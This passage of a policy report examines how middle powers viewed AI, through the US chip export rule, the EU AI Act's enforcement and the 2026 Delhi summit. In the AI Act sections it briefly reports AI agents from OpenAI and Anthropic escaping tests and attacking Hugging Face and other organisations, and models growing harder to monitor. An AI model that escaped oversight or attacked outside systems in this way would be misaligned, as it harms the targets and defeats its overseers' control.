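| B200 | 21,988 | 140,666 |
| GB300 | 13,193 | 84,400 |

To get the higher limit, a company had to remove Chinese suppliers from its supply chain and meet American government standards for cyber and physical security, as the Takshashila Institution's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025) explains. A government could also double its country's basic limit by reaching an agreement with Washington. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s needed no licence and did not count towards the limit. American cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon could apply for a separate, general permission to build data centres in tier 2 countries, as long as they put no more than 7% of their computing power in any one country.

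On 13 May, two days before exporters had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule and promised a replacement. It told its officials not to enforce the rule, so no country was ever held to the limits. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule would have burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

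### What tier 2 would have cost India

Tier 2 would barely have constrained the Indian government's own plans. Its national AI programme aimed to provide a little over 10,000 AI chips, according to Republic World's *Government Evaluates Impact of US AI Chip Restrictions on India’s AI Vision* (2025). Under tier 2, India could have imported almost five times as many H100s.

Private plans were much larger. Mukesh Ambani, the chairman of the conglomerate Reliance Industries, had announced a three-gigawatt data centre in Jamnagar, which CSIS says would have been the world's largest. If each B200 chip needs two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, three gigawatts could power 1.5 million chips. The 21,988 chips allowed under India's basic limit would have used 44 megawatts, or about 1.5% of the site's power. Doubling the limit by agreement would have raised this to 3%, and the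 higher limit for an approved company would have raised it to only about 9% by the end of 2027.

Reliance might still have found tenants. CSIS expected the owners of such sites to lease them to American cloud companies, because owners who waited for official approval would have loans to repay and no customers. India could then have hosted large data centres, but American companies would have controlled most of the chips in them.

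How much tier 2 would hurt India therefore depended on how much computing power the country would need. An official who thought 10,000 chips were plenty would have seen the rule as a nuisance, while one who shared Ambani's expectations would have seen it as a threat to one of the country's most ambitious industrial projects. That is why Leicht treats governments' reactions to the rule as evidence of what they believed about AI.

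### Leicht's argument from silence

In *The Awareness Gap*, an essay written after the rule's withdrawal, Leicht says he would have expected "international discussion, negotiation, outrage – anything". Instead, he saw no meaningful public reaction and little interest from presidents and prime ministers. He was even more puzzled that governments did not seem to be following the work on a replacement rule, since tier 2 countries had a chance to negotiate better terms and tier 1 countries could lose their access.

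Leicht thinks this ignorance will cause harm in three ways. Countries that fail to secure chips and access to AI models may, in desperation, accept Chinese-built systems on bad terms, as some did with roads and ports under China's Belt and Road programme. Others may try to slow AI down by restricting exports of the Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machines or passing rules that cut AI companies' foreign revenue, though Leicht has also argued against regulating AI from abroad. Finally, some countries may lose jobs to AI without gaining much from it. The United States can tax AI developers to support people who lose their jobs, but most other governments will find that harder.

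Some people who fear loss of control would not count the second outcome as a harm. A Dutch government that used ASML to hold back superintelligence would be advancing ControlAI's goal. Leicht wants governments to become aware of AI's importance so that they secure a share of it, but that awareness could instead lead them to obstruct AI.

He doubts that allied governments will wake up to AI's importance on their own. The American economy may grow a little faster than theirs each year, and they may fall further behind in using digital technology, but both trends already exist and cause little panic. In any single month, the news won't be bad enough to distract a government from whatever it is already dealing with. This part of the argument is more about salience than belief.

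Leicht was less pessimistic about alarm by June 2026. He told the podcast host Tom Reed that Europeans were rightly "freaking out" about AI's hacking abilities. A sudden change in what AI could do had got their attention where gradual trends had not. But he thought political awareness was months behind the decisions governments needed to make.

### The governments that protested

The European Commission objected on the day the rule came out. In a *Joint Statement*, two of its senior members, Virkkunen and Šefčovič, described the EU as "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". They had already complained to the Biden administration and said they looked forward to talking to the next one. Members of the European Parliament then scheduled a debate for 11 February because they worried that treating EU countries differently would undermine the single market and the EU's common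 approach to AI (European Parliament, *US export controls of AI chips*, 2025). The Commission was also collecting comments for a joint EU response and had asked EU countries to tell it about their separate talks with Washington (Bertuzzi and Pandiello, *EU prepares comments on US export control rules for AI chips*, 2025).

Poland was more persistent. Two days after the announcement, a deputy foreign minister raised it with the US ambassador, according to the Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press release following MFA Undersecretary of State Jakub Wiśniewski’s meeting with US* (2025). In February, Krzysztof Gawkowski, the deputy prime minister, raised it with Vice President Vance at the AI summit in Paris. A news story reposted by Froggyweb quotes Gawkowski's deputy, Dariusz Standerski, as saying there was "a big chance" of Poland joining tier 1.

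Switzerland's economics minister, Guy Parmelin, complained that the categories were hard to understand and asked whether the Americans wanted to slow Switzerland's development. Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance* reports an estimate that the limit would have allowed the country about 16,500 of the newest chips, and that its 20 largest companies could easily have used 60% of them. In April the government confirmed that it had hired Akin Gump, one of Washington's biggest lobbying firms, to help it gain full access to the chips (Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips*).

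India said the least in public. In January unnamed officials said only that ministries were "evaluating the impact". But in February Trump and Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, committed their countries to a plan for building more American AI infrastructure in India. In April officials from both governments joined companies and experts at a meeting that recommended loosening the rule. *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025) reports that participants wanted the limits to reflect a country's population, its use of AI and its friendliness to the United States. An executive from an American chip company warned that Indian demand would soon exceed the limit.

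Leicht was wrong to say the rule drew no meaningful public reaction, since a European commissioner, a Swiss minister and a Polish deputy prime minister all responded to it publicly. He has a better case if he means that governments did not treat it as a top priority. Most of the protests came from digital and economics ministers, and none of these four is known to have offered the United States a major concession in return for chips.

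### Other reasons to keep quiet

Governments that expected Trump to drop the rule had little reason to protest. The head of India's semiconductor industry association pointed out in January that the new administration would have time to change it before companies had to comply. Waiting turned out to be right, but it carried some risk, because CSIS thought Trump was more likely than not to keep and expand the rule.

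Some governments may also have preferred to complain in private. CSIS predicted that tier 2 countries would accept the limits publicly but resent them privately. If Standerski had not told a reporter about his minister's conversation with Vance, Poland would have appeared to complain less than it did. Leicht, who judged mostly by public reactions, could easily have missed other conversations like it.

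Tier 2 countries also had little to bargain with. They could hardly threaten to buy from China instead, because Nvidia's best chip was more than five times as powerful as Huawei's and Chinese factories could not meet demand at home. The countries with the most control over the chip supply chain, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, were all in tier 1 and had little to complain about. A government may decide not to object to a rule it strongly dislikes if it knows the objection will fail.

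For most countries the limit was also far above their current needs. Standerski told Polish radio that Poland was using less than 10% of it, so the rule would not hold back Polish AI in 2025 or 2026 but was a long-term problem (Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries with restricted AI* (2025)). His forecast depended on how fast demand would grow. If Poland had been using exactly 10% in January 2025 and its needs doubled every year, it would not have reached the limit until 2028, after the period the limit covered. If its needs quadrupled every year, it would have reached the limit in the autumn of 2026. Standerski's calm therefore fits Leicht's theory, because it made sense only if demand for AI would grow fairly slowly.

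Spending is better evidence of a government's beliefs than protests, since a government that privately expected computing power to become very valuable would have tried to get more of it even if it was sure the rule would be withdrawn. Leicht suggests this test himself, and says the leading powers seem to be planning five projects for each new one that most middle powers announce. Poland roughly fits this pattern. In November 2024 it announced plans to invest a billion zloty (€235 million) in AI, about a fifth of what it would cost to use its full chip limit. Gawkowski later promised an "AI Fund" of 4.5 billion zloty, but a leading Polish newspaper noted that most of this was EU money Poland was going to spend anyway.

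Takshashila Institution's *The AI Diffusion Framework Was Repealed. What Does This Mean For India?* (2025) suggests that India's electronics minister may have been responding to American attempts to control the technology when he talked of Indian-designed AI chips by 2029. If so, India understood the threat and responded with industrial policy instead of protests.

Low spending can also reflect a shortage of money or a lack of trust. Leicht says visits from the heads of AI companies have made many European policymakers more wary of bold claims about AI, because they suspect a sales pitch.

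### How the Emirates got their chips

The UAE is Leicht's only example of a middle power that understood the situation. It had money to buy chips and energy to run them, and it used both to negotiate. In an earlier deal, the Emirati technology company G42 had given up its investments in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft in exchange for Nvidia chips. Leicht thinks other governments were not prepared to make such sacrifices.

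The UAE then negotiated a larger deal with the Trump administration. Leicht says this deal was the immediate reason the administration withdrew the diffusion rule, which would not have allowed it. The Commerce Department's announcement does not mention the UAE, and Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft had all lobbied against the restrictions, so it is unclear how much the deal contributed. By November 2025, construction had begun in Abu Dhabi on a data centre for Stargate, a programme led by OpenAI.

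Belief alone would not have been enough for the UAE. G42 and its data centre business were planning about five gigawatts of capacity across the Middle East, and they could draw on money from state investors willing to wait decades for a return. In April 2025 experts at another Washington think tank, CNAS (2025), recommended keeping limits on the UAE and Saudi Arabia because those countries were able to overtake the United States. An equally convinced Polish government would have had much less to offer. The Emirati case therefore supports the idea that belief matters when a government also has leverage, but it provides little evidence about governments without leverage.

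The Emirati case also shows that belief in AI's importance need not lead to safety rules. G42's concessions addressed American fears about China, not about losing control of AI. The Emirates wanted more computing power, which helps companies develop AI faster.

The American government's reversal is another example, since the Biden and Trump administrations both took AI very seriously but adopted opposite policies on exporting chips. Biden's officials thought advanced AI might be so important to security that the United States and its closest allies had to keep the most powerful data centres on their own territory. According to Leicht, many of Trump's officials also wanted to win an AI race but thought the way to do it was to sell American AI as widely as possible.

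Leicht later worried about governments that had become convinced of AI's importance but drawn the wrong conclusion. His *Import Imperatives* criticises middle powers that respond by funding their own frontier models, which he thinks will almost certainly fail. He considers this perhaps the most dangerous position, because a government that has spent hundreds of millions on a national model will be tempted to wait another year for results, while one that has ignored AI can change course quickly after a shock. He told Reed that a group of allied democracies could in principle build a competitive model together for about $500 billion over four years, but that no finance ministry would currently agree to pay its share.

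### Why a published strategy is weak evidence

Many governments have published national AI strategies, but publishing one doesn't prove that a government takes AI seriously. Antoine and Chalmers compared the latest strategies of 56 countries in *How countries write their AI futures*, an LSE Business Review article. They scored each strategy on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They then grouped countries with similar profiles.

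The UAE was classed as "low-salience", along with Cyprus, Finland, Jamaica and Malawi, because its strategy dealt only lightly with each theme. Yet the country had done more than almost any other middle power to obtain advanced chips. Judging governments by their strategies would therefore have placed one of the most committed near the bottom.

The other groups are just as hard to match with behaviour. The American strategy was grouped with those of Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Moldova, and India's with those of China, Japan and Peru. Antoine and Chalmers studied what governments choose to emphasise and do not claim to measure commitment. None of their themes covers access to chips or the risk of losing control of AI, so a government could have strong views on either without affecting its score.

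The result also depends on which document they choose, because officials write each one for a particular purpose and audience. For the United States they used the 2025 AI Action Plan, and they note that the shorter legislative recommendations the same administration published in March 2026 would have placed the country differently.

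## The EU AI Act and the limits of regulating from outside the AI powers

A law with large fines is better evidence that policymakers take AI seriously than a published strategy, which commits a government to very little. The European Union passed such a law, the AI Act, in 2024. It gives the European Commission several of the powers that Liam Byrne's committee found missing in Britain, including the right to examine frontier models and to order a dangerous one off the market. The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026. By 6 December it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from tests, but had not opened a formal investigation of either company. EU policymakers thought AI was important enough to legislate, so doubts about its importance cannot fully explain why they have since moved slowly.

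### How general-purpose AI entered the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act focused on regulating uses of AI. It would ban a few, set strict rules for "high-risk" ones in fields such as employment and policing, and leave most alone. Models with thousands of possible uses did not fit this scheme. The European Parliament was already debating such models in the summer of 2022, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. ChatGPT's release that November made the debate much more urgent.

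In March 2023 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led the Parliament's work on the Act, proposed treating any AI that writes complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a conservative member, objected that this would cover many activities that were not risky at all. By June the Parliament had settled on a narrower rule, which would require developers of "foundation models", on which others build applications, to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy.

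In October negotiators were considering regular outside checks on the most capable models, whose abilities "may not yet be fully understood". This was a large change from less than five years earlier, when the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed red lines for AGI in a Commission expert group and, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, was not taken seriously.

Fear of losing control of AI was only one reason for the change. Many campaigners who wanted strict rules were more worried about bias, copyright and the power of a few large companies. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that talk of existential risk helped the industry by giving it access to politicians and distracting them from present harms. People who disagreed about why large models were dangerous could still vote for the same rules.

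### The French and German objections

Microsoft and OpenAI argued that the EU should regulate risky applications rather than the underlying models. In August 2023 the US government suggested edits, including one saying that the experts who checked models need only be "sufficiently" independent. But the most effective opposition came from inside the EU. France and Germany had promising start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes President Macron as lobbying openly for exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral. In November France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any regulation of foundation models, and the Parliament's negotiators walked out.

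The start-ups had remarkable access to government for their size. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) counts 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha and German ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023. Mistral, which had 22 employees, relied on Cédric O, a former French digital minister. While still a minister in 2022, O said Europe needed more AI regulation, even if that made its rules different from America's. Later, as an adviser to Mistral, he wrote that the Parliament's rules would effectively ban European language models. O may sincerely have changed his mind after seeing the draft, but his shares in Mistral also gave him a financial interest in the outcome.

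All of these governments thought AI mattered. Robert Habeck, the German economy minister, said Europe's future competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe. In April 2023, an internal memo had advised his ministry to make itself more visible on AI because the media were covering it so widely. Media attention drew the ministry into the subject, and the ministry then argued for lighter rules.

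The two sides reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks. All general-purpose models would face transparency rules, but only those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations would face stricter duties. Corporate Europe Observatory says that only GPT-4 met this threshold at the time. Mistral's chief executive called the final Act "perfectly manageable".

### What the Act requires of the largest models

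Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also notify the European Commission of these models, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among the systemic risks, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. EU law therefore covers loss of control, which the G7 ministers left out of their declaration.

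A voluntary code of practice describes how developers can comply with the Act, in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and can expect more questions from the Commission.

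The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers of increasing severity:

- The office can demand documents and information.
- If these are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary.
- If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

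The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

### Delay and simplification

The political mood in Brussels changed soon after the Act came into force in August 2024. The next month Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on Europe's weak competitiveness that singled out the Act and the EU's data protection rules as candidates for deregulation. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) says that within two weeks Meta was coordinating a campaign called "EU needs AI". At least a third of the supposedly European supporters of its open letter worked for Meta, received money from it or were close partners.

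In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. The part on AI has since become law. It postponed the rules on high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those on high-risk AI built into regulated products to August 2028. It also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

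Enforcement against developers of general-purpose models began on schedule on 2 August 2026. The amendments kept the rules that matter most for superintelligence, and the rules they postponed mainly concern how employers, public bodies and manufacturers use AI. The delays therefore don't show that Europe stopped worrying about frontier AI.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of the most advanced models received extra questions about systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed to Euractiv that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

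The Commission then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three other organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked for more details: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

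On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research and both companies' agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. The outcome matters because an AI system can do serious harm before its developer offers it for sale in Europe.

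Four months is a short time for a regulator. Christoph compares the Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, but issued no fines in the first year.

### Did policymakers stop believing?

European leaders still spoke of AI as dangerous in late 2026. The Commission's July announcement mentioned "AI acting outside human control", and Virkkunen warned that incidents like the Hugging Face attack would probably happen again. Uuk relays a *Financial Times* report that the EU was renewing its push for a global agreement, hoping the American midterms had weakened President Trump. Nobody has surveyed what these officials privately think, but there is little sign they had become less worried. Chatham House, a London think tank, attributes the EU's retreat from safety rules to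 industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and anxiety about growth.

Concern about competitiveness best explains the omnibus. The high-risk rules would have burdened many European businesses, and the technical standards those businesses needed to comply were not ready. If the Commission had mainly wanted to please the US government, it would more likely have postponed the rules for OpenAI and Google instead. But large American companies also wanted the omnibus, so it probably served several purposes.

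American pressure shows more clearly in decisions about fines. In February 2025 Joel Kaplan of Meta said the company would seek Trump's help whenever it felt that EU rules discriminated against it. LobbyControl reports that in March 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen postponed a competition-law fine of about €1 billion on Google to avoid retaliation. By late July the Commission had announced that it would fine Google €890 million, so fear of retaliation seems to have delayed the fine without preventing it. Trump then accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay a very big price.

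Staff shortages also limit enforcement. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, with 34 in its compliance team and 38 working on AI safety. The Commission had asked for 38 more posts. The organisation Pour Demain thinks supervising general-purpose models alone will require at least 160 people by 2030. National governments, which enforce other parts of the Act, were further behind. They were due to name a contact point for enforcement by August 2025, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

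### What the lobbying figures show

Segerie cites a Corporate Europe Observatory count of 97 senior Commission meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. The count covers only part of the year because it was published that November. The group later put industry's share for 2023 at 78%, compared with 87% in the first count. Members of the Parliament reported 277 meetings on AI by mid-October of that year, two-thirds of them with industry. The busiest month was March, when Benifei and Tudorache made their proposal.

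The industry's presence in Brussels has grown since. Digital companies and their trade groups had the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists in 2025, up from 699 in 2023, according to a count by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported in The Brussels Times' *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report*. Annual spending rose from €113 million to €151 million over the same period, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. There are about six digital lobbyists for each member of the AI Office, though this ratio exaggerates the imbalance on AI because the lobbyists also work on privacy, competition and other issues.

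The history of the drafts is better evidence of companies' influence than their meetings and budgets, which measure access. Companies may also spend most when they are losing. The Parliament's rules for foundation models became weaker between June and December 2023, while companies and the governments closest to them were asking for weaker rules. Before drafting the omnibus, the Commission held five workshops attended by 114 companies and nine civil-society organisations, and LobbyControl argues that the result closely matches what large technology companies had requested. But officials who wanted faster growth might have written something similar without being lobbied, so the match doesn't show how much the lobbying achieved.

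### Leicht's case against regulating from outside

Even a fully staffed AI Office would regulate companies that do their most important work in California. Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that middle powers cannot steer AI development in the United States or China, and that safety advocates should stop asking them to try.

The AI Act formally only sets conditions for selling AI in Europe, but developers are unlikely to build a separate model for Europe, so the conditions affect how they develop AI everywhere. People in Brussels call this the Brussels effect. Leicht thinks it works best the first time, when officials can agree on rules before many politicians are paying attention, and companies build the rules into their routines before opposition forms. The EU's data protection law may have succeeded this way. But AI is now a major political issue, and the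 US government closely watches who regulates its technology companies. Leicht expects that if a European rule becomes very burdensome, the developer will ask Washington for help and the EU will give way. He considers the code's safety chapter an effective way to apply the Act. California's SB 53 also makes developers disclose safety information, though, and he doubts that the Act adds enough to it to justify the effort.

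If Leicht is right about attention, campaigns to make politicians notice AI can weaken this kind of regulation, because presidents then fight over rules that technical officials could once have agreed on quietly.

He also thinks the attempt does harm. American opponents can dismiss safety rules as "European-style", and governments elsewhere distrust advocates who would use their country's bargaining power for a global cause. He wants these advocates to help their own countries defend themselves against criminals and terrorists who use AI, protect their economies, and avoid conflicts that advanced AI could cause. He would accept their governments becoming less interested in safety regulation as a result.

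The argument remains unsettled. The leading American developers signed the code, and the Commission announced the Google fine despite the risk of American retaliation, which suggests that the EU has more influence than Leicht allows. But by early December the Commission had not ordered an American developer to do anything costly under the AI Act. The argument would be properly tested only if the Commission issued such an order and Washington then made a threat in response.

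### A coalition to stop superintelligence

In a joint paper, ControlAI and Conjecture, an AI safety company, propose that middle powers act together to prevent superintelligence. Leicht, who opposes the idea, says coalition members would be prepared to threaten the United States, their ally, with sabotage of critical digital infrastructure. He praises the paper's candor about how much force it would take to change American policy from outside.

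Leicht's main objection is that each member of the coalition would gain a great deal by defecting. If the Netherlands stopped exporting ASML's chipmaking machines, which no other company can supply, it would lose revenue and risk American retaliation. A member that defected could ask Washington for chips and investment in return, and the Emirates' deal shows that the United States will reward cooperation generously. Governments would accept the losses of staying in only if they were convinced that superintelligence threatened their survival, and if it were common knowledge that the other members were equally convinced.

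### Influence through supply chains and purchasing

Others think middle powers can gain some influence without confronting the United States. Chatham House describes four options. A country can specialise in something others need, as the Netherlands does through ASML; align with one superpower, as the Emirates did; share resources with its neighbours; or hedge by buying from several suppliers. Each option has drawbacks. For example, an aligned country depends on its patron's goodwill, and everyone may suspect a country that hedges.

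*Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool computing power and research, and concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and other physical systems. Their governments would commit part of their purchasing to such AI. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so 1% would be €20 billion, twice the public money on offer for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories". Purchasing creates customers for European companies, unlike a threat to cut off supplies. The article advises against using machines like ASML's as leverage, because this would invite the confrontation that middle powers need to avoid.

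Washington might retaliate anyway, for instance by attaching conditions to chip licences. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains that the EU had joined in June. Under the draft, members could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with America's. It is unclear whether the department sent it.

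Certifying AI systems is a less confrontational form of influence. The United States and China cannot easily check each other's claims about AI. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that capable countries between them, such as South Korea, Singapore and India, can therefore gain influence by running audits that both sides trust. These audits would be most useful if the two powers already wanted an agreement.

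These proposals have very different goals, which makes it easy for their supporters to talk past each other.

| Proposal | What middle powers would do | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Make safety a condition of selling in Europe | Developers reduce serious risks in the models they sell everywhere |
| Conjecture and ControlAI | Threaten the AI powers together | Nobody builds superintelligence |
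| Leicht | Build defences and pursue national interests | Their people stay safe and prosperous whatever others build |
| Chatham House | Specialise, align, share or hedge | Reliable access to AI and some freedom of choice |
| Brookings | Pool resources and guarantee purchases | They depend on foreign AI without having to obey its owners |
| Tran | Audit and certify AI systems | They help shape rules that rival powers accept |

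Even if the last four all succeeded, American and Chinese companies could still build an uncontrollable superintelligence, and a country with excellent cyber defences and its own data centres would be exposed to it. Advocates who mainly worry about loss of control therefore cannot treat these four as a full substitute for changing what the leading developers do.

### Raising awareness when leverage is small

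If Leicht is right about leverage, convincing a European minister that AI matters is still useful, but the minister can do less with that belief than an American senator could. Leicht wants ministers to understand AI better. He thinks a government that grasps the threat of misuse but cannot regulate the models will have to pay for defences, which would also protect people elsewhere. If so, advocates who brief ministers in such countries should ask for laboratories that can detect new viruses or for better hospital security, and put less emphasis on licences for foreign developers.

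Leverage also varies between middle powers. A convinced Dutch prime minister could affect the supply of advanced chips, and a South Korean president the supply of memory. A government with no such industry would have to work through the EU or support a treaty. Advocates who want to slow frontier AI would probably gain most from persuading the few governments that control something the developers need, although those governments also have the most to lose from retaliation.

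The EU has enough legal power that its policymakers' beliefs about AI's importance can make some difference even if Washington resists. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years, and urged the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The office has asked for 38 more staff. European politicians can grant this request through the EU's own budget, so their response will give some indication of how highly they rank the problem.

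## The 2026 AI summit in Delhi: governments that heard the claims and doubted them

The declaration from the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, which 90 countries endorsed, does not mention loss of control over AI, a risk that EU law requires developers of the largest models to assess. Anton Leicht and the American policy analyst Dean Ball, who both attended, concluded that most officials there had heard the claims about AGI and dismissed them. If so, telling officials about AGI is not enough to persuade them, because they already know what some people expect and have reasons to doubt it. Some of those reasons were sound, and in the poorest states, even officials who fully believed the claims would have lacked the electricity, data and trained staff to do much with AI.

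### What happened in Delhi

Safety was the main subject when Britain started this series of summits at Bletchley Park in 2023, but by the Paris summit in 2025 governments were talking mostly about investment and use. Delhi went further in that direction. According to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, the summit drew delegates from more than 100 countries, over 20 heads of state, and the chief executives of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. India also admitted the public, and 300,000 people attended. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) calls the result "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". Attendees quoted in *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026) noticed fewer of the leaders who make policy than at earlier summits. The officials Leicht and Ball met may therefore not have been the most powerful.

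The agenda had seven themes, which the hosts called chakras: skills, access for disadvantaged people, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, sharing AI resources, and economic growth. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). The declaration's closest reference to frontier risk is a remark that understanding AI's "potential security aspects" remains important.

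That silence is weak evidence of what any one government believed. The United States, China, Russia, Iran, Britain, Spain and Canada all endorsed the text, and a document that all of them can accept will leave out a great deal. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his country totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States had refused to sign the Paris declaration a year earlier, and it probably supported this text only because it bound nobody.

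The companies' promises were also weaker than before. At the Seoul summit in 2024, developers agreed to define what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to build or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. In Delhi they agreed to share anonymised information about how people use AI and to test models in more languages. But IAPS notes that several companies never published the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul, so those commitments achieved less than their wording suggested.

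### What governments said about frontier AI

Some leaders did talk about losing control of AI. In his speech to other leaders on 19 February, Narendra Modi described the paperclip problem, a thought experiment in which a machine told only to make paperclips uses up the world's resources. He concluded that AI needs clear human values and guidance. The official summary, PMIndia's *PM’s remarks in Leaders’ Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), lists this as one of three suggestions, along with a trusted framework for data and "glass box" safety rules that outsiders can check. Modi then talked about India's 38,000 AI chips and its plans to install 24,000 more.

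Spain's speaker was more direct and called the loss of human control one of several risks that were "real and growing", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary* (2026). Guyana's vice president, Bharrat Jagdeo, imagined a phone that could run a model smarter than all human intelligence combined, and said this might be only a few years away. He spent the rest of his speech asking for help with ordinary uses of AI in small countries.

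Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary* (2026) also covers the ministers' session that followed, which was similarly mixed. Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, expected AI's impact to rival or exceed that of the Industrial Revolution within a few years. Canada announced support for LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's project to build AI systems that can police other AI systems. But most speakers in the two sessions talked about public services, data centres, skills and dependence on foreign technology. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said that when a few control the algorithms and infrastructure, the result is domination rather than innovation.

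People who wanted to discuss the worst risks could go to events run by AI Safety Connect, a group that meets at each AI summit and at the UN General Assembly. In Delhi it hosted private talks between senior people in the industry and a day of panels and demonstrations, where the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, spoke. Segerie says some policymakers left one of the group's summit events shaken after the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy put the chance of doom at 99.999%.

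The group's panel on 20 February shows how officials respond when someone raises AGI directly. The moderator, Eileen Donahoe, opened with the race towards AGI and superintelligence. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), Singapore's minister, Josephine Teo, replied that small states rely on foreign technology and do not always get to set the rules. She compared AI safety with deciding how long an aircraft must wait to take off after an Airbus A380, which takes research, tests and simulations. Malaysia's minister, Gobind Singh Deo, talked about scams and deepfakes, and warned that strong laws have little effect if no agency can enforce them. Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, said that developers should occasionally slow down or pause to test their systems.

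Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, told the same panel that the real danger was the race inside the leading companies, and that most of the world did not understand how great that danger was. None of the officials disputed this. They talked about what their own institutions could do. They may have doubted Tallinn, or they may have believed him but thought they had no influence over Californian companies.

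### What Leicht and Ball concluded

In *What AI Summits Are For*, written on the way to Delhi, Leicht predicted that the summit would produce no international governance, because America and China would decide how to govern frontier AI. But he thought it could help governments improve their national strategies, and that many middle powers were slowly recognizing AI's importance.

In *The Delhi Gap*, Leicht writes that hundreds of thousands of people attended a lively technology fair at the summit, while almost nobody except the AI companies and the American delegation took part in a serious discussion of frontier AI. The speeches by Spain and Canada, and the AI Safety Connect panel, suggest that he exaggerates how few took part. Leicht came home more pessimistic. He had long assumed that improvements in AI would eventually be enough to convince governments. He now thinks that people interpret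 such improvements to fit what they already believe, and that only real effects, such as accidents or job losses, will change their minds, probably too late.

Ball's account is in Hyperdimensional's *The Moving and the Still*. He writes that officials around the world mostly know that some Americans expect superintelligence soon, but choose to deny that this matters. Talking about it is impolite, and in many circles "a little discrediting". He lists three claims that people in Delhi seemed to take for granted:

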